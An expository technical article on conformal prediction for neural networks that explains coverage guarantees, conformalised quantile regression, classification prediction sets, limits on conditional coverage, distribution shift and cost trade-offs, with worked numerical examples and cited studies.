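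Azizi and colleagues also varied the information available for predicting house prices in Ames, Iowa. With only two features per house, the epistemic part of the interval was 3% as large as the aleatoric part. With all 80 features it was 7.7 times as large, and with all 80 features and only a fifth of the training data it was 250 times as large. These changes are in the expected direction, but the last figure came from the largest ratio γ₂/γ₁ they tried, so its exact size means little.

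UACQR, an earlier method by Rossellini and others, uses an ensemble of quantile models to widen the interval where their estimates disagree. CLEAR did better on 14 of the 17 datasets. On one of these, a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, one version of UACQR produced infinitely wide intervals in one of ten runs.

Average coverage can't show whether adding epistemic uncertainty works. In *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025), corrected quantile regression covered about 90% of outcomes on average across 13 datasets, and so did the methods that added epistemic uncertainty. *CREDO* (2026) therefore also compares its epistemic term on typical inputs and outliers. It samples quantile networks from an approximate posterior and builds an interval that encloses most of the sampled intervals, leaving out the most extreme endpoints. How much the interval widens on an unfamiliar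 input depends on how much the sampled networks disagree there, so errors in the approximate posterior affect the interval.

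## How does conformal prediction guarantee coverage for any network?

Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained network into intervals or sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It does this by measuring the network's errors on calibration data, which is held back from training. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed the method in the late 1990s. Unlike quantile regression alone, it guarantees average coverage for any network and any amount of calibration data. It assumes only that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

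### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which trains the network only once.

1. Train the network on part of the data.
2. Hold out n other data points for calibration.
3. Give each calibration point a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the outcome y fits the network's prediction for x. In regression the simplest score is the size of the error, |y − prediction|.
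4. Choose an error rate α, and let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Sort the n scores and call the k-th smallest q.
5. For a new input x, include every outcome y for which s(x, y) is at most q.

With 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose a network predicts delivery times, and the 90th smallest of its 99 errors is 12 minutes. If it predicts 30 minutes for a new order, the interval runs from 18 to 42 minutes.

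The rule can't give a useful interval when there are too few calibration points. With eight points and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 8.1, so k is 9, but there is no ninth score. The interval then has to include every possible outcome. A useful 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration points, and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

### The proof by ranks

After training, the network is a fixed function, so each point's score depends only on that point. If the 99 calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, so are their 100 scores. If no two scores are equal, the new point's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

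The set includes the true outcome if that outcome's score has rank 90 or lower, because the score is then no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. At any higher rank, at least 90 calibration scores are smaller, so the set misses it. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly 90/100.

The same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1) for any n. This is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

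The formula for k uses n + 1 because the new point also takes a place in the ranking. With ten calibration points and a 90% target, the rule picks the tenth smallest score, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Picking the ninth would give 9/11, or 82%.

The calibration points have to be separate from the training data because a network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Scores from training examples would be too small, and so would q.

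The proof makes no assumption about the network's accuracy. Suppose the scores in a ten-class problem were random numbers unrelated to the images. Each class would then have a probability of about 0.9 of being in the set, so the set would contain about nine of the ten classes and include the correct class 90% of the time. A bad network makes the sets larger but does not reduce their average coverage.

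Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives several proofs of the coverage guarantee, all of which depend on exchangeability.

The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of the calibration points, the new input and its outcome, so it need not hold for any particular input. A method that covers 95% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones satisfies the guarantee if 80% of inputs are easy. Coverage with one particular calibration set can also be above or below 90%.

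### What one user gets

Most users calibrate once and then apply the same q to thousands of predictions. If q happens to be too low, all those predictions have lower coverage than intended.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let F(s) be the probability that a new point's score is at most s, so the user's long-run coverage is F(q). If the scores are continuous, applying F to a random score gives a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The user's coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n such numbers. If the calibration points are independent, it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with

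mean = k / (n + 1)

variance = k(n + 1 − k) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)]

With 99 calibration points and k = 90, true coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points across calibration sets. About 46% of users would have true coverage below 90%, and about 6% would have it below 85%. With 999 points, the standard deviation is 0.95 points, and almost nobody would fall below 85%. The usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, but as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the lower tail determines how often someone gets a calibration set that gives poor coverage.

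A cautious user can choose a larger k. With 99 points, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives a probability of about 97% that the true coverage is at least 90%. The intervals are wider and cover 95% of outcomes on average.

A larger calibration set keeps the coverage closer to its target. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend about 1,000 points for most purposes, which usually keeps the coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. Halving the standard deviation of the coverage takes four times as many points. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows how to find the smallest calibration set for a chosen tolerance. Keeping the coverage within one percentage point of 90%, with 90% probability, takes roughly 2,500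 points.

Measured coverage varies more than true coverage because the test set is finite too, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. With 99 calibration points and 100 test points, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is 4.2 points, so a result of 86% does not indicate a mistake.

### Intervals that vary in width

The absolute error gives every input an interval of the same width, 24 minutes in the delivery example. This is wasteful if some deliveries are much more predictable than others. The usual remedy is to divide the error by an estimate of the uncertainty, u(x):

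s(x, y) = |y − prediction| / u(x)

The interval is then the prediction plus or minus q · u(x). If q is 1.5, an order with u = 2 gets an interval of ±3 minutes and one with u = 6 gets ±9.

Angelopoulos and Bates list several choices for u(x), including the standard deviation from a network trained with a Gaussian likelihood and the spread of predictions across an ensemble or across dropout masks. Multiplying u(x) by a positive constant doesn't change the intervals, because q is divided by the same constant. This removes one difficulty with deep ensembles, whose disagreement can depend on the width of the networks as well as on the data. This rescaling doesn't help when u(x) ranks the inputs badly, as dropout's spread did in the gap experiment.

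One could also train a second network to predict the size of the first network's errors. Romano and colleagues point out that the second network has to learn from errors on the training data, where a large first network may make almost none. Those errors then give little indication of where the first network will be wrong on new data.

A Bayesian model can also supply the score, as minus the predictive density at y. The interval or set then contains the outcomes with the highest predictive density. Angelopoulos and Bates cite a proof that, if the Bayesian model is correct and some technical conditions hold, these sets have the smallest average size of any with the same coverage. If the prior or the approximation to the posterior is poor, the sets may be larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

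### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues combined conformal prediction with the quantile networks of the previous section, which already produce intervals of varying width. In their method, conformalised quantile regression or CQR, the score is

s(x, y) = max(lower − y, y − upper)

This is the distance from y to the nearer end of the interval, positive if y is outside and negative if it is inside. For an interval from 40 to 60, an outcome of 63 scores 3 and an outcome of 58 scores −2. If q is 3, CQR widens every interval by 3 at each end, so this one becomes 37 to 63. If the network's intervals are too wide, q is negative and CQR narrows them. With q = −2, this interval would become 42 to 58.

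The CQR experiments used 11 datasets, each with 20 random splits. The conformal methods used half the training data to train the network and half for calibration. The table shows the results for neural networks with a target coverage of 90%. Interval widths are relative to the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Error divided by a predicted error | 1.81 | 90.0% |
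| Quantile network, no calibration | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| CQR | 1.40 | 90.1% |

All three conformal methods reached the target, and CQR had the narrowest intervals. They were even narrower than those of the uncalibrated network, which had twice as much training data and lower coverage. Romano and colleagues suggest that this is because CQR can shrink intervals that are too wide, and because they tuned the levels of the quantiles that the network estimated. This tuning is safe, since calibration corrects the coverage afterwards.

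CQR guarantees a limit on the total share of misses, but not how they divide between the two ends of the interval. In the earlier example of repair waits, nearly all the misses could be waits longer than the interval's upper end. A second version calibrates each end separately, so that at most 5% of outcomes fall below the interval and at most 5% above it. This increased the average interval width for neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58.

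CQR adds the same amount to every interval, so it widens an interval of width 2 by as much as one of width 20. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) compared CQR on 12 datasets with two variants that widen intervals proportionally. CQR had the narrowest intervals on all 12, though some of the differences were tiny. One variant occasionally produced extremely wide intervals because it divides by the distance between the predicted median and one end of the interval, which can be close to zero.

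Sesia and Candès also varied how much of the data went to training. When the training set was too small, the network learned the quantiles badly and the intervals adapted poorly to the input, while too few calibration points made coverage erratic. They recommend using 70% to 90% of the data for training, which may leave few calibration points when the dataset is small. On 1,030 samples of concrete, CQR's coverage had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over ten repetitions with the split that gave the narrowest intervals.

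With plenty of data, calibration can correct large errors. In *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026) trained networks to reproduce six processes in a weather model, such as the melting of ice into rain. The coverage of their quantile networks ranged from 84% to 96% before calibration and from 89% to 91% after. Ordinary networks with constant-width intervals had coverage of 88% to 91%.

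With 1.6 million independent calibration points, the Beta distribution would have a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, far less than these deviations from 90%. But the points came from a small number of simulated days and resemble one another, so the effective sample size is much smaller. The calibration days were also in 2022 and the test days in 2023. Simm and colleagues accept that the data may not be quite exchangeable.

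### Prediction sets for classifiers

For a classifier, the simplest score is 1 minus the probability the network gives the class. If the threshold q is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often.

Adaptive prediction sets, or APS, use cumulative probabilities instead. To score a class, sort the classes from most to least probable and add up the probabilities until you reach that class. Suppose a network gives these probabilities for a photograph:

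| Class | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fox | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Wolf | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Rabbit | 0.03 | 1.00 |

If calibration gives q = 0.92, the classes that score no more than q are cat, dog and fox. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.96 for another photograph, that photograph's set would be empty. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by also including the class that takes the total probability past q, which can't reduce coverage. The first set then also includes "wolf", and the second contains only "cat".

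If the network's probabilities were exactly right, one could stop adding labels to the set once their total probability reached 90%. Calibration replaces that 90% threshold with the total this network needs for its sets to contain the true label 90% of the time. An overconfident network needs a higher total.

APS can produce large sets when there are many classes, because the network spreads a little probability over many unlikely ones. Two later scores address this. RAPS penalizes classes far down the ranking, and SAPS keeps only the largest probability and otherwise uses the ranks.

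All three scores depend on softmax probabilities, which can be nearly the same for easy and hard images. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100, in which a network classified two images with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. It was right about the first, but for the second it ranked the correct class 27th.

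They found a clearer difference in the scores z that the network calculates before the softmax. Adding 10 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax discards the scores' overall level. The quantity log Σ exp(zⱼ) retains that level, and was 32.5 for the easy image and 14.1 for the hard one. Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply the nonconformity scores by a smoothed version of this quantity. If the new threshold were 20, for example, the limit on the cumulative probability would be 20/32.5 = 0.62 for the easy image and 20/14.1 = 1.42 for the hard one. Because 1.42 is greater than 1, the hard image's set would contain every class.

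The next table gives the average number of classes in the sets for CIFAR-100. Coverage was on target throughout.

| Score | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.2 | 6.9 | 25.8 |
| APS, rescaled | 3.2 | 6.5 | 22.9 |
| RAPS | 3.1 | 8.2 | 30.9 |
| RAPS, rescaled | 3.1 | 6.2 | 23.6 |
| SAPS | 2.9 | 7.5 | 29.8 |
| SAPS, rescaled | 2.9 | 5.9 | 22.9 |

Rescaling made no difference at 90% coverage but helped at higher levels. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% made the sets at least seven times as large, a much bigger effect than the choice of method. Rescaling is not a dependable test for unfamiliar images, because the class scores of a ReLU network can keep growing far from the training data.

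### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction can't train the network on the calibration points. Full conformal prediction, the original version, uses every labelled point for both training and calibration, but it has to train a new model for each candidate outcome.

1. Pick a candidate outcome y for the new input x, and add the pair (x, y) to the n labelled points.
2. Train the model on all n + 1 points.
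3. Score all n + 1 points with this model.
4. Include y if its score is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other n.
5. Repeat for every other candidate.

When the candidate is the true outcome, training treats all n + 1 points alike, so their scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. The results for the other candidates affect only the size of the set. Because the model is also fitted to the new point, fitting improves its score in the same way as the others, so the method needs no separate calibration data.

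Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate label, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 rounds of training for each image it classifies. Regression has infinitely many candidate values. This much retraining is infeasible for deep networks, so researchers have looked for models they can refit quickly.

In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) kept CLIP, a large pretrained network, fixed and refitted only a linear classifier on its features. CLIP was trained on images and their captions and can make an initial prediction of an image's class given only the class names. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they estimated that refitting the classifier by gradient descent would take about 500 seconds per image. They reduced this time in two steps.

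The first step replaces gradient descent with a classifier that has an explicit formula. Adding one example changes the formula's main matrix in a simple way, so the computer can update the old solution instead of recomputing it. This took 0.33 seconds per image. The second step uses CLIP's initial predictions to discard unlikely classes before any refitting, which reduced the time to 0.03 seconds. This step is itself a conformal procedure, with an error rate of 0.5%. The full procedure then runs on the remaining classes with an error rate of 9.5%, so the chance that either stage excludes the correct class is at most 10%.

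The comparison covered 11 image collections, with an average of 16 labelled images per class. Split conformal prediction used half of the labelled images to train its classifier and the other half for calibration.

| Method | Coverage | Mean set size | Median set size | Sets with one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 90.7% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 64% |
| Full | 90.1% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Full, after discarding classes | 90.7% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 68% |

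Full conformal prediction produced more single-class sets, but its largest sets were larger, so its mean set size was no better. Its coverage also varied less between samples of labelled images. The spread matched that of a method that calibrated on all the images, while the split method's spread was about 20% larger. This advantage matters most for small collections. On ImageNet, calibrating on half of the 16,000 labelled images would already give coverage a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points.

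The fast classifier weakens the guarantee because it doesn't treat all n + 1 points exactly alike. To keep its formula stable, it includes a term calculated from the labelled images but not the new one. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that the coverage proof therefore doesn't apply to it. They found negligible differences between it and exact versions, but with only four labelled images per class, the coverage of full conformal prediction fell slightly below the target.

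### When training is random

The randomness of neural network training raises another problem for full conformal prediction. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that the method can be invalid even if the order of the data doesn't affect the probability distribution of the trained model. Four earlier papers had wrongly stated that this condition was enough.

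A simple counterexample has two labelled points, one new point and α = 1/3. The scoring procedure ignores the data. It draws one random number between 0 and 1 as the score for both labelled points, then draws another for the new point. Each score has the same distribution whatever the order of the data. But the new score is larger than the other two half the time, so the set misses the true outcome with probability 1/2 instead of at most 1/3. The rank argument fails because the two labelled points always have equal scores, so the three scores are not exchangeable.

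Sornwanee proves that the guarantee does hold if the randomness in each score is also independent of the randomness in the others. Versions of full conformal prediction that train a separate model to score each point meet this condition if every training run uses a fresh random seed. The scores can share some randomness, such as the starting weights, provided that they are independent once those weights are fixed. Programmers often reuse one seed for every run to make their results reproducible, but this can break the condition when training uses random batches. Sharing a seed is safe if the order of the data has no effect on training, as when every step uses the whole dataset.

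Split conformal prediction avoids the problem because all the randomness of training occurs before calibration begins. An unlucky seed may have produced a poor network, but the network is the same function for every calibration point and every new input.

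## When does a conformal guarantee say too little, or fail?

Suppose a hospital's prediction intervals have 95% coverage for nine tenths of its patients and only 45% for the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The intervals meet a 90% target even though they miss the true value for 55% of the patients in the smaller group.

Conformal prediction allows this because it guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs. A patient would prefer conditional coverage:

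P(outcome is in the interval | input is x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

Here the patient's details x are fixed, and only the outcome and the data used to build the interval are random. "Almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.

### Why no method can guarantee it for every input

With finite data and no assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage. Vladimir Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. As Barber, Candès and colleagues state the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability. With continuous measurements such as blood pressure, that means almost every input. The result does not apply to yes-or-no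 inputs, because the same values recur and a method can learn from the repeats.

The proof compares two distributions that a finite dataset can rarely distinguish. If a tiny region around x contains one input in a million, then with probability 99.9% none of 1,000 examples falls in it. The second distribution differs from the first only inside this region, where its outcomes are uniform between −B and B. To cover 90% of them, the method's intervals need an expected length of at least 0.9 × 2B. The method almost always receives the same data under the first distribution, so its intervals in the region must be nearly as long on average. Since B can be arbitrarily large, no finite expected length is enough.

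One procedure meets the requirement by randomly returning every possible value 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. Barber and colleagues note that its output contains no information about the data.

The problem is easier if the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. Examples near x are then informative about x, and Lei and Wasserman's method approaches conditional coverage as the data grow, though they say it is unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists impossibility results, similar to those for prediction intervals, for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

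Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one group of that size, the group's miss rate would be 0.5%/10% = 5%. With Gaussian noise, the intervals would be 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that when inputs are continuous, no method can do meaningfully better. The requirement is this demanding because it applies even to groups of patients who have nothing in common.

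### Coverage for chosen groups

A more achievable goal is coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as age bands. If the groups do not overlap, one can calibrate each separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each group. Lei and Wasserman tested a version of this on 1,000 simulated points, with the inputs divided into ten bins. A single threshold covered too many outcomes at one end of the range and too few at the other. Separate calibration corrected this but made the sets larger overall.

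Calibrating each group separately leaves less data for each one. If 1,000 calibration points are split equally among 20 groups, each group gets 50, and its coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

Overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, need a different method. Barber and colleagues calculate an interval for every group that contains the patient and use the widest. This is valid, but it can be very conservative and hard to compute. It also fails to help when the collection of groups is too rich. Suppose the groups are all the balls of similar inputs that hold at least a tenth of the population. If each input consists of 3,000 continuous measurements and there are fewer than 1,500 labelled examples, covering every ball is as hard as covering every group of that size. (This proof requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable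 data, not just independent data.)

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) replaces the single threshold q with a threshold g(x) that varies with the input, and leaves the network unchanged.

1. Give each group an adjustable number, and let g(x) be the sum of the numbers for the groups that contain x.
2. For a candidate outcome y, add the new point to the n calibration points and fit g to all n + 1 nonconformity scores, using the pinball loss at level 1 − α.
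3. Include y in the set if its score is at most g(x).

With one group that contains everyone, g is a constant and the method reduces to split conformal prediction. The guarantee holds because g minimizes the pinball loss, so a small change to one group's number can't reduce the loss. Apart from ties, a share 1 − α of the scores in that group therefore lies below g. The fit treats the new point like all the others, so its score is below g with the same probability. A shortcut avoids refitting g for every candidate.

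Coverage in each group is at least 1 − α, and if the scores are continuous it exceeds this by at most

(number of groups) / [(n + 1) · (share of the population in the group)]

With five groups and 999 calibration points, coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of the population is between 90% and 95%. A randomised version achieves exactly 90%. Ordinary quantile regression on the scores, which leaves the new point out of the fit, noticeably missed its target in simulations when the number of groups was 5% or 10% of the number of calibration points.

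The same method protects against some changes in the population. If a hospital chooses age bands as its groups, coverage still holds for a new population with a different mix of those bands, provided the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Smooth functions, such as bumps centred on different ages, can replace the groups. For very flexible classes of functions, exact coverage is impossible, so Gibbs and colleagues penalise complicated thresholds and estimate the resulting coverage for each shift. In a simulation with two such shifts, the estimates matched the measured coverage.

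### Measuring conditional coverage

Since no method can guarantee conditional coverage, users have to measure how far their intervals fall short of it. This is difficult because each input usually occurs only once, so its observed coverage is either 0 or 1. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, record whether the interval for each test point contained the outcome, then train a classifier to predict this from the input. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting 90%.

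Their recommended measure, L1-ERT, gives each test point a score of

covered − 0.9, if the classifier predicts more than 90% coverage

0.9 − covered, if it predicts less

where "covered" is 1 or 0. Each point's prediction comes from a classifier trained on other points. The average score estimates the mean gap between coverage at a given input and 90%. In the hospital example, a perfect classifier would give 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09. A poor classifier gives a lower expected score, so the measure is a lower bound.

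Braun and colleagues tested it on artificial data with eight input variables, only one of which affected the noise. They used 1,500 test points to compare constant-width intervals, whose true mean gap was 0.098, with ideal intervals that had 90% coverage everywhere.

| Measure | Constant width | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap across clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
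| Worst-slab coverage | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Clustering the inputs did not reveal the problem, because the clusters mixed easy and hard cases. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found in any slice of the input space. It should be 0.90 for the ideal intervals, but a search over many slices of limited data usually finds one with low coverage by chance.

The estimated L1-ERT depends on the classifier. On eight real datasets, clustering recovered on average 34% of the largest L1-ERT found by any classifier, while LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered 69%. A value near zero may therefore mean that the classifier is weak.

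They then compared 13 conformal methods on 12 regression datasets. The table below shows four of the methods on two of the datasets. The gap is L1-ERT in percentage points.

| Method | Gap, ailerons | Size, ailerons | Gap, bank8FM | Size, bank8FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 4.6 | 1.39 | 9.8 | 0.81 |
| Error divided by estimated spread | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| CQR | 5.0 | 1.50 | 5.3 | 0.80 |
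| Smallest volume | 3.1 | 1.37 | 5.9 | 0.71 |

Dividing by the estimated spread gave the smallest gap of the four methods on both datasets. The resulting sets were 28% larger than those of the volume-minimising method on bank8FM, but slightly smaller on ailerons. Across all the datasets, methods designed for conditional coverage had the smallest gaps but often larger sets. So choosing a method only for its short intervals can make coverage less even.

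The comparison for image classifiers was less clear. On CIFAR-100, the simple score based on the probability of the class did better on L1-ERT than the score based on cumulative probabilities (0.007 compared with 0.041). A version of the measure that penalises extreme failures more heavily reversed the ranking. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the simple score's many empty sets, which cannot contain the right class.

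Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Conformal Prediction Assessment*) also train a model to predict coverage, but their index is the average distance between its predictions and 90%. They used the index to rank nine interval methods in four simulated settings where they could calculate the true coverage. The weighted rank correlations with the true ranking were between 0.78 and 0.90. They suggest using at least about 800 examples. Unlike L1-ERT, their index is not a lower bound, because random errors in the predicted coverage make it positive even when the intervals are ideal.

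Their bicycle rental example shows how such a diagnosis can help. Constant-width intervals had close to 90% coverage overall but clearly lower coverage during commuting hours, when demand varies most. Dividing the errors by an estimate of their size reduced the problem, and CQR had the most even coverage through the day. The evidence that their index picks good methods on real data is weaker, because they checked the choices with worst-slab coverage.

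### When the data change

The conformal guarantee assumes that new data are exchangeable with the calibration data. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, and then even marginal coverage can fail. Suppose a company calibrates its delivery predictions in summer and finds that 90% of errors are below 12 minutes. If the errors are Gaussian and double in size in winter, an interval of ±12 minutes covers only 59% of deliveries, and calibrating on more summer data would not fix this.

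Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and others introduced in 2019, handles covariate shift. This means that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input does not. The method gives each point the weight

w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the old data

It then sorts the calibration scores and sets the threshold q at the score where the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total. The total includes the weight of the new point, whose score is treated as infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

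For example, suppose half the patients in the calibration data are over 60, compared with 80% at a new hospital. Older patients get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and younger ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Because the weights are uneven, 100 such points carry about as much information as 74 equally weighted ones. If the new point's own weight exceeds a fraction α of the total weight, the interval includes every possible outcome, which is sensible because almost none of the calibration data is relevant to that point.

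The coverage guarantee requires the correct density ratio, which users rarely know. They can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, but then the guarantee depends on how accurate the classifier's probabilities are. The ratio is very hard to estimate for photographs, which have thousands of pixel values. The method does not apply to the winter example if the season is not among the inputs, because the same order then has a different distribution of delivery times in winter.

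Adaptive conformal inference, proposed by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, needs no density ratio. It applies when predictions come one after another and each true outcome arrives before the next prediction. The method adjusts the error rate used for calibration after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the interval at step t missed the outcome and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval. Each success raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

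When αₜ falls to zero or below, the interval includes everything, so the next step can't be a miss and αₜ rises again. When it reaches 1 or more, the set is empty and the reverse happens. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps then gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. If α₁ is 0.1, the share of misses over 10,000 steps is between 9.1% and 10.9%. Over 100 steps, the bound is 0.91, which is useless. A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up the response to change, but makes the interval widths less stable.

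Adaptive conformal inference guarantees coverage only on average over time, so coverage can still be poor in a particular week, much as a marginal guarantee allows poor coverage for a particular group. The intervals could miss repeatedly just after a change, then be too wide later, which would restore the average. The method also needs prompt feedback, which is available for deliveries but not for five-year survival after cancer treatment.

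### Calibrating once, with few patients

A user who calibrates only once may get poor coverage. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this makes the claim that conformal prediction is valid for any sample size misleading in medicine. They trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images, then calibrated it many times with a 90% coverage target. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images.

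The Beta distribution from the previous section predicts these results well. With ten points, the probability of coverage below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, and with 200 points it is between 1% and 2%. The warning is still sound. A hospital with ten calibration images has no higher score to use as a more cautious threshold, because the threshold is already the largest of the ten. Group-wise guarantees make the shortage worse, because even a large dataset may have only ten labelled cases of a rare disease. Kladny and colleagues say that guarantees for a single calibration set are useful only when the set is very large, but their results suggest that a few hundred points are often enough for one overall threshold.

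### How much information does coverage leave out?

A method can have the right coverage and still tell users little about which predictions to trust. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, calculates the loss for methods that apply one distribution of errors to every input, as constant-width conformal intervals do. Let R be the prediction error. However much calibration data there is, the expected negative log-likelihood of such a method exceeds the lowest possible value by at least

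I(R; X) = mutual information between the error and the input

This is zero only if the errors have the same distribution for every input. Better predictions of the average outcome may not reduce it, because the spread of the errors can still vary with the input.

For example, suppose errors are uniform between −1 and 1 for half the inputs (the easy ones) and between −10 and 10 for the other half (the hard ones). A constant-width 90% interval extends 8 in each direction. It covers all the easy cases, where ±0.9 would have been enough for 90% coverage, but only 80% of the hard ones. The mutual information is 0.53 with natural logarithms. Cotton also interprets it as the growth rate of a gambler's wealth. Someone who knew which inputs were easy and bet against odds based on the pooled errors could multiply their money by about 1.7 per bet in the long run.

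Dividing the errors by their true spread would remove all the loss in this example. Cotton acknowledges that the result does not apply to methods whose intervals adapt to the input, such as CQR and group-wise calibration. He also says conformal prediction is often ideal when coverage is the goal, as in drawing up a shortlist. The result is a strong argument against constant-width intervals and against reporting coverage alone, but a weak one against conformal prediction in general.

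Defenders reply that guaranteeing coverage on average is more than other methods do. Christoph Molnar, whose 2023 introduction Cotton quotes, points out that Bayesian posteriors and the bootstrap are not guaranteed to work well on new data. None of the other methods described so far guarantees coverage for an arbitrary network with a finite amount of data, and quantile networks can fall far short of their target coverage.

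But intervals with guaranteed average coverage can still be poor. In the example above, a model that estimated the spread well but had no guarantee might cover 89% of both easy and hard cases, and most users would prefer it to one with a guaranteed average of 90% that covers 100% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. Users can also combine the two approaches, because a conformal step can correct the average coverage of a Bayesian model or an ensemble, and Cotton recommends applying it last. The defenders' argument is weakest under distribution shift, where a conformal interval has no more formal protection than the underlying model unless the user can estimate the change or gets prompt feedback.

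## Which method is most reliable for its cost?

Conformal prediction can correct the average coverage of any other method, so the remaining choice is which method to apply it to and how much computation to use. In the table, T is the number of dropout passes, M the number of ensemble members or sampling chains, and S the number of sampled networks. The last row lists what conformal prediction adds to the method it corrects.

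| Method | Training runs | Stored networks | Passes per prediction | Extra labelled data | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | 1, plus a covariance matrix | 1 | none | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | T | none | none |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M | none | none |
| Sampled networks | M, plus the sampling | S | S | none | exact posterior, in the limit of an endless run |
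| Quantile regression | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | correct quantiles, in the limit of unlimited data |
| Split conformal prediction | +0 | +0 | +0 | ideally several hundred examples | average coverage with finite data |

The guarantees for small-batch sampling and quantile regression hold only in the limit, and only under certain conditions. Sampling approaches the exact posterior only if the step size shrinks towards zero, and quantile regression needs a network flexible enough to represent the true quantiles. Conformal prediction needs exchangeable data, and it requires setting aside labelled examples that could have been used for training.

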